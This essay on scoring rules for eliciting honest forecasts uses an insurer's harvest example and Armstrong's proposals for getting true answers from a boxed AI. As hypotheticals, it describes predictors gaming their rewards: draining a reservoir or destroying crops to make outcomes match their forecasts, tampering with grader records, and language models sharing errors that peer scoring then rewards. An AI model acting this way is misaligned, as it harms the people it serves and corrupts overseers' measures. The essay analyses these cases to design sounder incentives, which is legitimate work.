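Sometimes no one will ever observe the outcome. For example, the insurer may be unable to inspect a remote district and have only a satellite estimate. If she wants to know the share of the harvest lost, and the satellite's errors average zero whatever the predictor knows, she can use the estimate in place of X in the quadratic reward. The expected reward depends on X only through its average, so the best report stays the same.

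A yes-or-no question is harder because the errors can't average zero. If farmers suffered a heavy loss, a wrong reading can only be "no". Suppose the satellite misses 20% of heavy losses and falsely reports a heavy loss in 10% of other cases. If the predictor thinks the probability of a heavy loss is 0.16, it will put the probability of a "yes" reading at 0.16 × 0.8 + 0.84 × 0.1 = 0.212. If the insurer scores the report against the satellite reading, the predictor will report 0.212 instead of 0.16.

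Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, show how to correct any strictly proper score for errors like these. Let m be the rate of misses and f the rate of false alarms. Let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the ordinary scores for a report of q when the event does and doesn't happen. The grader pays R(q, 1) if the imperfect reading is "yes" and R(q, 0) if it is "no":

R(q, 1) = [(1 − f) · S(q, 1) − m · S(q, 0)] / (1 − m − f)

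R(q, 0) = [(1 − m) · S(q, 0) − f · S(q, 1)] / (1 − m − f)

If the event happens, the reading is "yes" with probability 1 − m and "no" with probability m. Averaging the two payments with these weights cancels the S(q, 0) terms and leaves S(q, 1). If the event doesn't happen, the S(q, 1) terms cancel and the average is S(q, 0). So the predictor expects the same reward as if the grader knew the outcome.

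For the quadratic reward, the correction replaces the indicator with a number below 0 or above 1. In the satellite example, a reading of "yes" counts as (1 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about 1.286, and a reading of "no" counts as −0.1 / 0.7, or about −0.143. The predictor expects an average of 0.212 × 1.286 − 0.788 × 0.143 = 0.16, so it reports 0.16.

The correction makes the rewards noisier. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, the variance of the reward for an honest report is about 2.5 times as large in this example as it would be if the insurer knew the truth. If the satellite's miss rate and false alarm rate were both 45%, the variance would be about 185 times as large. If the two rates add up to exactly 1, the reading provides no information about the event, and the formula divides by zero.

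The insurer also has to know the satellite's error rates, and once the true outcome is given, the predictor's information must not help it predict the satellite's mistakes. Suppose the predictor notices that the district is under thick cloud, which raises the false-alarm rate there to 50%. Its probability for a heavy loss is still 0.16, but its probability for a "yes" reading is now 0.548. If the insurer still uses 10% in her formula, the predictor expects to earn the most by reporting (0.548 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.64 instead of the 0.16 it believes.

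### Scoring predictors against each other

If there is no satellite either, the insurer might compare the predictor with other predictors, but the simplest way of doing this works badly. Suppose she asks two agronomists and gives each the quadratic reward, using the other's report in place of the outcome. Each earns 0.0324 if both honestly report 0.18, but 1 if both report 1. With squared error they would have no reason to prefer 1, but they would still earn the maximum by agreeing on any number.

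Researchers call better versions of this idea *peer prediction*. In one version, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answers and predict how others will answer, and the scoring uses these predictions. Liu and colleagues observe that the organiser then doesn't need to know in advance how people's information is related, but that the extra questions make more work for respondents.

Their own method asks each predictor only for its probabilities on many similar questions. To score one predictor on one question, the grader picks another predictor at random and turns its report into a "yes" or "no" by a random draw, so that a report of 0.7 becomes "yes" with probability 0.7. This answer replaces the satellite reading in the surrogate formula. The grader still needs the answer's error rates, and can work them out from how often the predictors agree.

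Suppose 20% of districts suffer heavy losses. The drawn answers are "yes" in 80% of these districts and in 10% of the others. The grader doesn't know any of this, but can count how often one randomly chosen answer is "yes", how often two from the same district are both "yes", and how often three are:

- One answer: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24
- Two answers: 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.136
- Three answers: 0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 0.1032

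If the answers were independent, two would both be "yes" about 5.8% of the time (0.24²). Agreement beyond that shows how closely the answers follow the truth, provided the truth is the only thing linking them. The three counts give three equations for three unknowns: the share of districts with heavy losses, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

The equations have two solutions, the correct one and its mirror image, in which 80% of districts suffer heavy losses and the predictors are usually wrong. To choose between them, the grader only needs to know whether heavy losses occur in more than half of districts. Liu and colleagues prove that counting agreement among four or more answers adds no information.

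A predictor can't influence the answer that the grader compares it with, or the estimated error rates, because both come from other predictors' reports. With enough questions and predictors, it therefore does best to be honest, even if the others aren't. This result depends on several assumptions:

- The questions are independent and similar enough for the error rates to be the same throughout.
- Each predictor follows the same strategy on every question, whether or not that strategy is honest.
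- Given the truth, one predictor's information says nothing about another's.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 datasets of human forecasts and trivia answers with known outcomes. The method's assumptions probably didn't hold exactly in any of them. In nine datasets, forecasters' surrogate scores correlated above 0.8 with their real scores. Of the forecasters in the top 10% by surrogate score, 40% were also in the top 10% by Brier score. The method became less reliable when there were only four or five forecasts per question.

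Such results are hard to check when nobody knows the truth. *Replication Markets* (2020) used surrogate scores for forecasts about whether scientific findings would replicate, and gave more weight to forecasters with higher scores. It acknowledges that without the real outcomes, it can't claim much about whether the higher-scoring forecasters were the best ones.

### Rewarding a shared mistake

The third assumption is the most worrying. Suppose a newspaper predicts heavy losses in 20% of districts, chosen without any knowledge of the outcomes, and every predictor but one copies it. The copiers' answers agree, so any one, two or three of them are all "yes" 20% of the time. The equations then give a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, and the grader treats the newspaper's predictions as the truth. Suppose the remaining predictor has visited a district that the newspaper called safe, and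 believes the probability of heavy losses there is 0.9. Under the quadratic reward, it earns −0.81 if it reports 0.9 and 0 if it reports 0, so it does best to copy the newspaper too.

Liu and colleagues say that if predictors can use side information of this kind to coordinate their answers, no mechanism without access to the truth can guarantee honest reports. Language models that learned from much of the same text could easily share errors in this way. An insurer who scored several of them against one another might reward them for repeating a common misconception.

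The insurer can't detect the problem from the reports alone, but she could by inspecting a few randomly chosen districts. She would find that the copied answers missed 80% of the heavy losses and gave false alarms in 20% of the other districts. Because these rates add up to 1, she would know that the answers were worthless as a substitute for the truth.

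## Making the incentive strong enough

The incentive to be honest is weaker if the insurer inspects only a few districts or asks about a condition that rarely happens. Suppose she asks how much of the harvest farmers would lose after a huge volcanic eruption, and the predictor gives such an eruption a one-in-a-million chance this year. Under the called-off quadratic reward, a misreport of size d lowers the expected reward by P(B) · d², so an error of 0.1 lowers it by 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸. If she also inspects just one district in ten, the expected loss falls to 10⁻⁹, which is a ten-thousandth of a cent if each unit of reward is worth $1,000. In the design from *True answers from AI*, the small probability that the message is erased reduces the expected loss further.

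The honest report still has the highest expected score, but by so little that almost any other influence can determine what the predictor reports. The predictor has no reason to refine a rough guess if the effort outweighs the tiny gain in score. Rounding can remove the difference altogether, since the common 32-bit number format stores 0.5 and 0.50000001 as the same value. A system that learns from reward would learn almost nothing about eruptions, because its trainer could score only about one report in a million.

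When B is unlikely, even a tiny side interest can change the answer substantially. If someone pays the predictor an extra ε × q, its best report under the called-off reward rises by ε / (2P(B)), up to the maximum of 1. The seed company's bonus of 0.1 × q raised the unconditional report by only 0.05, but it would raise the report on the drought question from 0.5 to 0.75. On the eruption question, an extra 0.000001 × q would raise the report by 0.5.

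### Raising the stakes

One remedy is to multiply the reward by 1/P(B). With a multiplier of one million, an error of 0.1 on the eruption question lowers the expected reward by 0.01, as it would without a condition. The multiplier doesn't have to be exact. If the insurer thinks the chance of an eruption is two in a million and multiplies by 500,000, the honest report is still best, but an error lowers the expected reward by half as much as she intended.

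But she shouldn't take the multiplier from the predictor's own answer. Suppose she asks for the probability of a drought, gives the quadratic reward for that answer, and divides the called-off reward by the reported probability. With the harvest numbers, the predictor expects a total of 0.29 if it honestly reports 0.2, but 0.53 if it reports 0.1. Reporting a lower probability increases the multiplier, and the predictor gains more from that than it loses by misreporting. She should set the multiplier in advance, using weather records or another forecaster.

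Even a well-chosen multiplier has drawbacks. The insurer would owe up to a million units of reward in the same year that the eruption ruined her business. If the predictor doubts that she could pay, the incentive weakens again. If the insurer is instead training a learner, one eruption would produce an adjustment a million times the usual size, which could undo everything the learner had learned from other questions.

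The multiplier also makes tampering more attractive. Suppose the predictor sees a one-in-ten-thousand chance of falsifying the grader's records to show an eruption and a total loss. If it reports 1, that chance is worth 0.0001 units without the multiplier and 100 units with it. The rewards for honesty grow by the same factor, but the effort of tampering and the punishment for it may not.

The expected reward a predictor loses by misreporting also depends on how sharply the rule's convex curve bends. If the insurer is confident that the answer lies between 0.45 and 0.55, she can bend the curve ten times as sharply there and leave it straight everywhere else. A predictor who reports 0.45 when the truth is 0.5 then loses ten times as much expected reward as under the quadratic reward, and the possible rewards still run from −1 to 1. But the predictor no longer has a reason to distinguish 0.2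 from 0.3, and if the condition has only a one-in-a-million chance of being met, the incentive remains very small even after a tenfold increase.

The logarithmic reward is more helpful when the event she asks about is unlikely. If the true probability is one in a million, reporting two in a million lowers the expected reward by 10⁻¹² under the quadratic rule and by about 3 × 10⁻⁷ under the logarithmic one. The logarithmic reward doesn't help when the condition B is rare, because calling off the score when B doesn't happen multiplies every expected loss by P(B), whichever reward she uses.

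She can sometimes avoid the problem by asking about more likely events. Suppose a dam can fail only if there is an extremely wet spring (probability 0.01), the spillway then blocks (0.01 given such a spring), and the wall then gives way (0.01 given both). The probability of failure is one in a million. If she asks for it directly with the quadratic reward, doubling the answer lowers the predictor's expected reward by 10⁻¹². If she asks for the three probabilities separately, with called-off scores for the last two, doubling the last one lowers the expected reward by 0.0001 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁸, ten thousand times as much. She has to be sure, though, that the dam can't fail in some other way.

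In the eruption example, she could ask about losses after any eruption large enough to dim the sun noticeably. If the predictor gives such an eruption a 1% chance, an error of 0.1 lowers its expected score by 0.0001. She would then have to judge how much worse the huge eruption would be.

### Conditions that only a miracle would explain

Very unlikely conditions cause another problem that no multiplier can fix. Suppose the insurer asks for the expected loss given that the district's weather station records 90°C. An honest agronomist would predict an ordinary harvest, because a broken thermometer is by far the most likely explanation. The insurer would learn nothing about extreme heat from this answer, even though it is correct.

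Armstrong discussed an extreme version of this in a 2016 post, *True answers from AI miraculous hypotheses*. He imagined a process that prints a random message and a questioner who asks the AI how good the consequences would be, given that the process prints a particular text. The 18 characters of "To be or not to be" take 126 bits in a simple encoding, so the chance of printing them at random is about 10⁻³⁸. Armstrong argued that nobody should trust the laws of physics enough to put the chance of interference that low. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to some unknown being choosing the message, and a one-in-a-million chance that such a being would choose this line. Interference is then about a trillion times as likely as chance to have produced the text, so the AI's honest answer would mostly describe a world in which such a being exists.

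Some of these "miraculous hypotheses" cancel out, because a strange physical process could favour one string of bits as easily as another. Armstrong didn't expect them all to cancel, because an intelligent being would probably favour meaningful messages. His simplest remedy is to allow fewer messages. If the questioner wants to know which of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index to invest in, the process can print a five-bit number instead of a company's name, so that each number has a probability of 1/32. He also suggested describing the random process to the AI in full, so that its answers assume the process works as described. Another of his suggestions was to have the AI group the possible messages into sets that are each reasonably likely and have similar consequences.

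The questioner can detect the problem by asking the AI for the most and least likely messages and their probabilities. If the process is supposed to make every message equally likely but the two probabilities differ a lot, the AI is taking miracles into account. She can find the message length at which this starts by repeating the test with longer and longer messages. Armstrong's greatest worry was that some being might read the AI's own message even after it was erased. The AI would then have a reason to influence that being, and even its probability estimates might not be honest.

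### Paying for research

A rare condition weakens the predictor's incentive to investigate as well as its incentive to report honestly, because an investigation costs the same amount whether or not the condition happens. An insurer who mainly wants the predictor to investigate can choose a rule for that purpose. Under a payment of 1 − (q − X)², finding out whether a drought is coming is worth 0.0256 to the predictor, because it would move the predictor's report from 0.18 to either 0.5 or 0.1.

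Suppose she instead pays 0.5 + 0.61 × (X − 0.18) for any report above 0.18, and 0.5 − 0.61 × (X − 0.18) for any report below it. These payments also stay between 0 and 1 (to within rounding). Without further information, the predictor's expected payment is 0.5 whichever side it chooses. If it knows whether there will be a drought, it can choose the right side, which raises its expected payment to 0.5 + 0.61 × (0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.08), or about 0.578. The information is now worth about 0.078, three times as much as before.

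The convex curve for this rule is V-shaped, with its point at the predictor's starting expectation. The curve bends only there, and new evidence is certain to move the report away from that point. But the rule is only weakly proper, since a report of 0.3 earns the same as a report of 0.5. The insurer can make it strictly proper by basing a tenth of the payment on squared error, which lowers the value of the information only to about 0.073. She also has to know roughly what the predictor believes before it investigates. If it starts at 0.25 and the available evidence could only move it to 0.2 or 0.3, both reports would be on the same side of the V, and the predictor would gain nothing from the V-shaped part of the payment by investigating.

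### Risk-averse predictors

A *risk-averse* predictor values an extra unit of reward less when it already has more, so it will give up some average reward to make its possible payoffs more equal.

The direction of the resulting error depends on which reward the insurer uses. Suppose she asks for the probability of a drought and adds 1 to each reward to keep the payments positive. Under squared error, a predictor that reports q receives 1 − (1 − q)² in a drought and 1 − q² otherwise, which are equal at q = 0.5. Under the quadratic reward, it receives 1 + 2q − q² in a drought and 1 − q² otherwise, which are equal only at q = 0. A predictor that believes the probability is 0.2 and values each payment at its square root reports about 0.26 under squared error and about 0.18 under the quadratic reward. A predictor that cared only about its worst possible payoff would report 0.5 under the first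 and 0 under the second, whatever it believed. The two rewards differ by an X² term, which therefore matters to a risk-averse predictor even though the report doesn't affect it.

A designer who writes the reward directly into an AI system's goal avoids this problem, because the system then values reward linearly by definition. The problem could return if she rewards the system with money or computing time. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to prefer, for example, $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, so that a misaligned system would accept a modest payment rather than attempt a rebellion. If a scoring rule paid such a system in dollars, risk aversion would skew its forecasts in the same way.

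### Paying in lottery tickets

The insurer can remove the effect of risk aversion by paying with a chance of winning a fixed prize. The economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published the best-known version, the *binarized scoring rule*, in 2013. The grader computes the squared error, (q − X)², and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The predictor wins the prize if the number is larger than the squared error and gets nothing otherwise.

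The predictor's chance of winning is then 1 − (q − X)², averaged over its beliefs about X. Because there are only two possible payoffs, a predictor that prefers winning to losing should want the highest chance of winning, however risk-averse it is. The honest report gives that chance. To make the report conditional on a drought, the insurer can give the predictor a fixed chance of winning in years without one. If droughts are rare, she can't compensate by multiplying the chances of winning, because no chance can exceed 1. She would have to offer a larger prize.

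*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people respond to this rule as the theory predicts. The experimenters told undergraduates in Pittsburgh the probability that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one. The participants then reported how likely they thought red was, for a chance to win $8. Because the participants knew the true probability, the experimenters could identify false reports. The table shows the chance of winning for a participant who knows that the probability of red is 0.8.

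| Reported probability of red | Chance if red | Chance if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If a participant reports 0.7 instead of 0.8, the overall chance of winning falls by only one percentage point, worth 8 cents, while the chance of winning if the urn is blue rises from 36% to 51%.

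Each session lasted ten rounds, and in each round participants made one guess from the stated probability alone and two more after seeing balls drawn from the urn. The experimenters ran three sessions, each with a target of 20 people, for each of four versions of the experiment:

- In the "Information" version, they told participants that honesty maximised their chance of winning, and the screen showed the chances of winning for any report a participant considered.
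- In the "No-Information" version, they left out all the numbers about the incentives.
- In the "Feedback" version, participants saw the chances they had earned only at the end of each round.
- In the last version, participants got the same information as in the first, along with a calculator that worked out their overall chance of winning.

People often reported false probabilities in the Information version, and their false reports leaned towards 50%. In an earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation*, the error rate was above 40%, and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. Without the numbers, false reports were much less common and had no systematic direction. In the Feedback version, the error rate started low and rose to the Information level as participants learned how the payments worked. The calculator removed the lean towards 50%, but many reports were still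 false.

In a further test, Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs and asked participants to choose a pair of chances from a list like the one in the table. Most still didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance, and again they tended to choose pairs nearer the middle. This suggests that the errors came from the incentives rather than from confusion about what a probability is.

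The errors were large enough to change the conclusions of other research. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known 2007 experiment, which found that men were more confident than women about how they would rank in a competition, and that this helped explain why more men chose to compete. They found the same gap in confidence when they left out the numbers about the incentives, but it disappeared when they included them.

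The No-Information participants didn't know the exact payments, so they can't have been responding to them. An insurer who asks human experts might therefore do best to tell them that honesty maximises their chance of winning, without showing them a table of chances. This advice doesn't apply to a program that computes its best report, because the program needs the formula.

Other studies suggest that a good scoring rule isn't enough to get accurate reports from people. Zihlmann (2026) finds in *Compressed Beliefs* that an uninformative default in the design of the question affects people's reports even when the incentives are sound. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compares several incentive methods online with just asking people for their beliefs. According to its summary, the methods' theoretical advantages did not always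 lead to better data.

### When the predictor has money riding on the event

Lottery tickets don't help if the predictor's other income depends on the event. Suppose the predictor is a farmer whose income is 1 in a drought year and 4 in any other year. He values money at its square root and believes the probability of a drought is 0.2. Under the quadratic reward, a higher report pays him more in a drought, when he needs the money most, so he uses the forecast as insurance, which economists call *hedging*. He reports 0.29, whereas he would have reported 0.18 if his income were 1 in every year.

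Smaller rewards distort his report more. If the reward is tiny compared with his income, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to him in a drought as in another year. He therefore reports as if the odds of a drought were twice what he believes, which gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or one third. A small lottery prize has the same effect, because it too is worth twice as much to him in a drought. If the insurer knew his income and his attitude to money, she could correct the report, but it would be easier to ask someone who doesn't farm in the district.

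A predictor may also care about what people do with its report. A farmer who hopes for drought aid gains if officials believe a high forecast, so he might inflate his report even if he values money linearly, just as he would for the seed company's bonus. If the insurer can't remove this interest, she has to make the reward large enough to outweigh it.

### Forecasts that distort the main task

The scoring rule can also interfere with the predictor's other work. Suppose a farmer can grow wheat, which is equally likely to bring him a profit of 0 or 1, or barley, which will certainly bring 0.45. Wheat is more profitable on average. But if the insurer also asks him for a forecast q of his profit X and pays him −(q − X)², he expects to lose 0.25 on the forecast if he grows wheat and nothing if he grows barley. His expected total is then 0.25 for wheat and 0.45 for barley, so he grows barley because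 it is easier to predict.

Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?*, propose a *counterfactual scoring rule* for such cases. The insurer asks the farmer to predict his profit for both crops, whichever he grows, and scores both predictions. The farmer now expects to lose 0.25 on the forecasts with either crop, so his expected total is 0.25 for wheat and 0.20 for barley, and he grows wheat. Each prediction still has its own squared-error reward, so he reports both honestly. To deal with risk aversion, Chen and colleagues turn the total into a chance of winning a fixed prize.

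They apply the counterfactual rule to the competition experiment that Danz and colleagues repeated. Participants choose to be paid either for each correct answer or by their rank in a tournament, and then estimate their chance of earning at least a given amount. A participant with three brilliant opponents would expect to come last, so she should choose payment per answer. But if she enters the tournament, she can be certain of losing and make an almost perfect forecast. Under the counterfactual rule, she estimates her chances for both forms of payment, so entering the tournament no longer improves her forecasting score.

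The number of questions grows with the number of choices, but the insurer can often ask fewer. If a farmer can plant anywhere from 1 to 100 acres and the yield per acre is the same throughout, she needs only his expected yield per acre, which she can multiply by any acreage. In general, Chen and colleagues make a table with a row for each choice and a column for each way the world might turn out. They show that she needs only enough questions to reconstruct every row. A later version, *The Counterfactual Scoring Rule*, reduces the number further by using what the payment for the main task already covers, and proves that this number is the minimum. Alternatively, she can group similar choices and accept a little distortion.

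The grader also has to know how the choices the predictor didn't make would have turned out. In the laboratory, the experimenter has every participant's answers and can calculate who would have won a tournament. On a farm that grew only barley, nobody observes the profit from wheat, so the insurer would have to estimate it from a trial plot or a similar field nearby.

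## When the predictor also chooses the question, the condition or the action

The farmer who grew barley because it was easier to predict was choosing the quantity that he had to forecast. Even a strictly proper rule can give a predictor this kind of preference. An honest predictor expects a reward of g(Q), where g is the rule's convex curve and Q is its true expectation, so it expects more from some questions than from others. Under a called-off score, it expects

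P(B) · g(E[X|B]).

This preference causes trouble only when the predictor can influence which question the insurer asks or whether there is a drought.

For example, the predictor might be a program that also runs the district's reservoir. By draining the reservoir early, it could raise the probability of a drought from 0.2 to 0.6. If the average loss in a drought stayed at 0.5, its expected reward under the called-off quadratic rule would rise from 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05 to 0.15. Under called-off squared error, an honest predictor's expected score in a drought is minus the variance of X given a drought, or −0.06. Draining the reservoir would then lower its expected reward from −0.012 to −0.036, so it would do better to prevent droughts. In general, the predictor gains by making B more likely if its expected score given B is positive, and less likely if that score is negative.

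Whether the predictor gains or loses by causing a drought can depend on details of the reward that didn't matter before. If the insurer adds 1 to the squared-error reward in drought years to avoid charging the predictor, the predictor's expected score in a drought becomes 0.94, and it now gains by causing one.

She could remove the incentive by paying a flat fee in years without a drought, equal to what the predictor expects to earn in a drought. Under the quadratic reward this fee is 0.25, but she can't calculate it without knowing the answer to her own question. Basing the fee on the report doesn't work, because if she pays q² in years without a drought for a report of q, the predictor expects 0.2q + 0.6q² in total and does best to report 1. She would do better to set the fee by a rough guess. With a fee of 0.2, the predictor would gain only 0.05 from a drought instead of 0.25.

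The same preference appears if an agronomist can choose which of 200 districts to forecast. He does best to choose the most predictable district under squared error, but the one where he expects the largest loss under the quadratic reward. The insurer might well want to know which district he expects to have the largest loss.

### Letting the predictor name the answer

Armstrong used this preference deliberately, to make an AI search for an answer as well as report a number. In the version that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe, the AI names a value x and a probability q, and the grader scores q as a forecast of whether X will equal x. Whatever x the AI names, its best q is the true probability of x, so its expected reward is g of that probability. If g is increasing, the AI maximizes this reward by naming the most likely value. With the quadratic reward, the predictor in the harvest example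 would name a loss of 0.08 and give it a probability of 0.76. Its expected reward would be 0.76² = 0.5776, compared with 0.0144 if it named a loss of 0.70.

The requirement that g be increasing is easy to overlook. Under squared error, a predictor that names a value and honestly reports its probability p expects a score of −p(1 − p). This is −0.1824 for a loss of 0.08, but 0 for a loss that the predictor considers impossible. The predictor would therefore do best to name a loss it considers impossible, say 0.33, and give it a probability of 0, which is honest but useless.

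*True answers from AI* extends the idea to a random process that prints a message. The AI can name the most likely message, or the message y with the highest E[X·I_y], where I_y is 1 if the process prints y and 0 otherwise. To find the least likely message, the grader scores the AI's probability that the process will *not* print the message it names. The post also proposes finding the lowest E[X·I_y] by replacing X with 1 − X, but this works only if all messages are equally likely. Otherwise the AI scores best by naming the message with the highest P(y) − E[X·I_y], which favours likely messages. Replacing X·I_y with 1 − X·I_y would fix this.

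### Finding the worst condition

Suppose that exactly one of two pests will reach the district this year. The predictor gives aphids a probability of 0.9 and expects them to destroy 0.5 of the harvest if they come. It gives locusts a probability of 0.1 and expects them to destroy 0.8. The insurer wants to know which pest would do more damage if it came. She lets the predictor name a pest and a loss, and applies the quadratic reward only if that pest arrives. The predictor expects a reward of 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.225 if it names aphids and 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 if it names locusts. It therefore names aphids, because they are more likely to arrive, even though it expects locusts would do more damage.

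In *True answers from AI miraculous hypotheses*, Armstrong repairs this by replacing the square with a higher power. For any r above 1, the reward is

−(r − 1)q^r + r·q^(r−1)·X,

multiplied by the indicator of the named condition. This is the tangent formula for the curve q^r, and r = 2 gives the quadratic reward. Whichever pest the predictor names, its best report is still the expected loss given that pest. Its expected reward is the pest's probability times the expected loss to the power r. Raising r therefore increases the relative advantage of the more damaging pest, while the probabilities count only once.

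| r | Expected reward for aphids | Expected reward for locusts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2250 | 0.0640 |
| 3 | 0.1125 | 0.0512 |
| 4 | 0.0563 | 0.0410 |
| 5 | 0.0281 | 0.0328 |

The predictor names locusts once r reaches 5. Some value of r is always large enough, because (0.8 / 0.5)^r exceeds 9, the ratio of the two probabilities, as r grows. But the value she needs depends on the numbers she is asking about. If locusts would destroy 0.51 of the harvest instead of 0.8, r would have to reach 111, and the expected reward would be below 10⁻³³.

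*True answers from AI* concedes that nobody can know the right r in advance. Armstrong suggested trying several values in independent runs and using any information about how much the probabilities vary. If no pest is more than nine times as likely as another, the named pest's expected loss is at least 1/9^(1/r) times the highest expected loss. With r = 24, that is about 91%, which may be close enough.

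There are often easier methods than the power rule. If the insurer can list the pests, she can ask for the expected loss given each one and compare the answers herself. If she knows their probabilities, she can divide each called-off score by the probability of its condition. The predictor's expected reward is then 0.25 for aphids and 0.64 for locusts. The power rule is for cases with too many conditions to list, such as every genome that someone could insert into a bacterium. Even then, the ordinary quadratic reward is enough if a process prints every string with equal probability, unless the strings are so long that miraculous explanations dominate the answer.

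### The case against squared error

A commenter on one of Armstrong's posts asked why he hadn't used squared error, a standard way to train a system to make predictions. Armstrong first objected that squaring an uncertain quantity causes errors because E[X²] isn't E[X]². When the commenter pressed him, he agreed that squared error elicits the expectation from a boxed AI.

But he had another objection, which applies if the AI finds a way to affect X other than through its report. Under the quadratic reward, an honest AI's expected reward is E[X]², so it does best to make X large and report the expectation honestly. Under squared error, its expected reward is minus the variance of X, so it does best to make X predictable, whether high or low.

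In Armstrong's posts, X measures something good, such as how well things turn out for the questioner. In the harvest example it measures a loss, which makes the quadratic reward dangerous too. If the program that forecasts the loss also controls the irrigation, it can earn more under both the quadratic reward and squared error by cutting off the water, destroying the crop and reporting 1. It would then earn a quadratic reward of 1, instead of the 0.0324 it expects from an ordinary harvest, or 0 under squared error, instead of an expected −0.0437.

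If the insurer asks for the share of the harvest *saved*, the quadratic reward favours a good harvest. The program's expected reward is 0.82² = 0.6724 in an ordinary year and 0 if it destroys everything. Squared error still favours destroying the crop, because the variance of the share saved equals the variance of the share lost. So a designer who uses the quadratic reward should define X so that larger values are better, in case the predictor has more influence than she thinks.

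Squared error also fails when the predictor has to name the worst pest. The predictor's expected loss would be the pest's probability times the variance of the damage, so it would minimize that loss by naming a pest it is sure will never come.

### A user who acts on the forecasts

A forecaster with no direct control over events can still influence them if someone uses his forecasts to make decisions. Suppose the insurer can subsidise either pumps or a new kind of seed, and counts the year as a success if farmers lose less than a tenth of the harvest. An agronomist believes the chance of success is 0.6 with pumps and 0.2 with the seed. The insurer asks him for both probabilities, subsidises whichever option he gives the higher probability, and scores only the forecast for that option, because nobody will learn how the other would have turned out.

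| Option | Chance of success | Honest expert expects, squared error | Honest expert expects, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Seed | 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 |

Under squared error, the agronomist expects a better score if the decision maker chooses the seed, because its failure is easier to predict than the pumps' success. He can honestly report 0.2 for the seed but falsely report 0.1 for the pumps instead of 0.6. She then subsidises the seed, and her chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.2. She can't catch him by checking his record, because she can check only his forecast for the seed, which was honest. Under the quadratic reward, he does better if she chooses the pumps, so he has no reason to lie.

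The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010, using an example of two actions with chances of success of 0.5 and 0.25. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works through the example with squared error, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) does so with the logarithmic reward. In both versions, the expert gains by reporting 0.2 for the better action. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) explains that some actions can be worth more to the expert than others because only the chosen action's forecast can be scored.

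Othman and Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule can solve the problem if the user always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule works the same way if you swap the labels "success" and "failure". The squared-error and logarithmic rewards are both symmetric. The quadratic reward isn't, because for a yes-or-no outcome it equals the squared-error reward plus a bonus of 1 for success. Damani and colleagues' reward has a similar bonus for a correct answer.

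Even with the bonus, the agronomist has no strict incentive to be honest about the option the insurer rejects. He could report 0.5 for the seed and lose nothing, because she would still choose the pumps. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, call a rule *quasi-strictly proper* if honesty is optimal overall and strictly necessary only for the actions the user might take. They credit Othman and Sandholm with showing that no rule can do better when the choice is deterministic. The insurer can therefore rely on the forecast for the pumps but shouldn't reuse the seed forecast next year.

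All of this assumes that her choice affects what she can observe. Suppose instead that she is deciding how much reinsurance to buy. The harvest will be the same whatever she buys, so she can work out afterwards what any purchase would have earned. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows how to use this to score a recommendation. If the insurer pays the agronomist according to what his recommended purchase would have earned, whether or not she followed his advice, he does best to recommend the purchase with the highest expected earnings.

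### Selling the expert a share

When the outcome is either success or failure, a single probability fully describes the agronomist's beliefs about an action. If the insurer cares about the share of the harvest saved, she may want more than its expectation, such as its variance. She could normally elicit the variance by adding a quadratic reward for the square of the share.

This no longer works if the agronomist's advice determines what she does. Suppose he is sure that pumps would save 0.6 of the harvest and thinks the seed is equally likely to save all of it or none. With both rewards, he expects a total of 0.6² + 0.36² = 0.4896 if he recommends the pumps and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if he recommends the seed. He therefore recommends the seed, although he expects it to save less of the harvest.

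Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that this problem is general. If a rule always makes it optimal for the expert to recommend the best action, it can strictly reward him for reporting that action's expected value to the user, but not for reporting anything else about its outcome. Suppose two actions save the same share on average, but an honest expert expects a larger reward for recommending one of them. If the insurer improved the other action slightly, he would still recommend the first, even though it was now worse. His expected reward must therefore be the same for every distribution with the same average. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that he then loses nothing by reporting a false distribution with the right average, as long as it doesn't rule out anything that could happen.

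They also show that every rule with this property amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the user's project. Each share pays 1 for each unit of value the user gets, and the price rises as the expert buys more. He buys until the next share costs as much as he expects it to pay, which reveals the project's expected value. Under the quadratic reward, reporting q buys 2q shares for a total of q², after which the next share costs q. If the agronomist expects the pumps to save 0.6, he buys 1.2 shares for 0.36, expects them to pay 0.72, and expects to keep 0.36. Because his shares pay more when the user gets more value, he also gains by recommending the best option.

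No expert should therefore be able to profit from the project's failure, the way a short-seller profits from a company's failure. The insurer must also pay an expert who tells her nothing new, because his shares have value whatever he knows.

A decision maker can have one expert recommend an action and another predict its result. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the first expert receives a payment proportional to the result, and the second receives a Brier score for the prediction. The second expert can't change the choice of action, so he has no reason to favour a predictable one.

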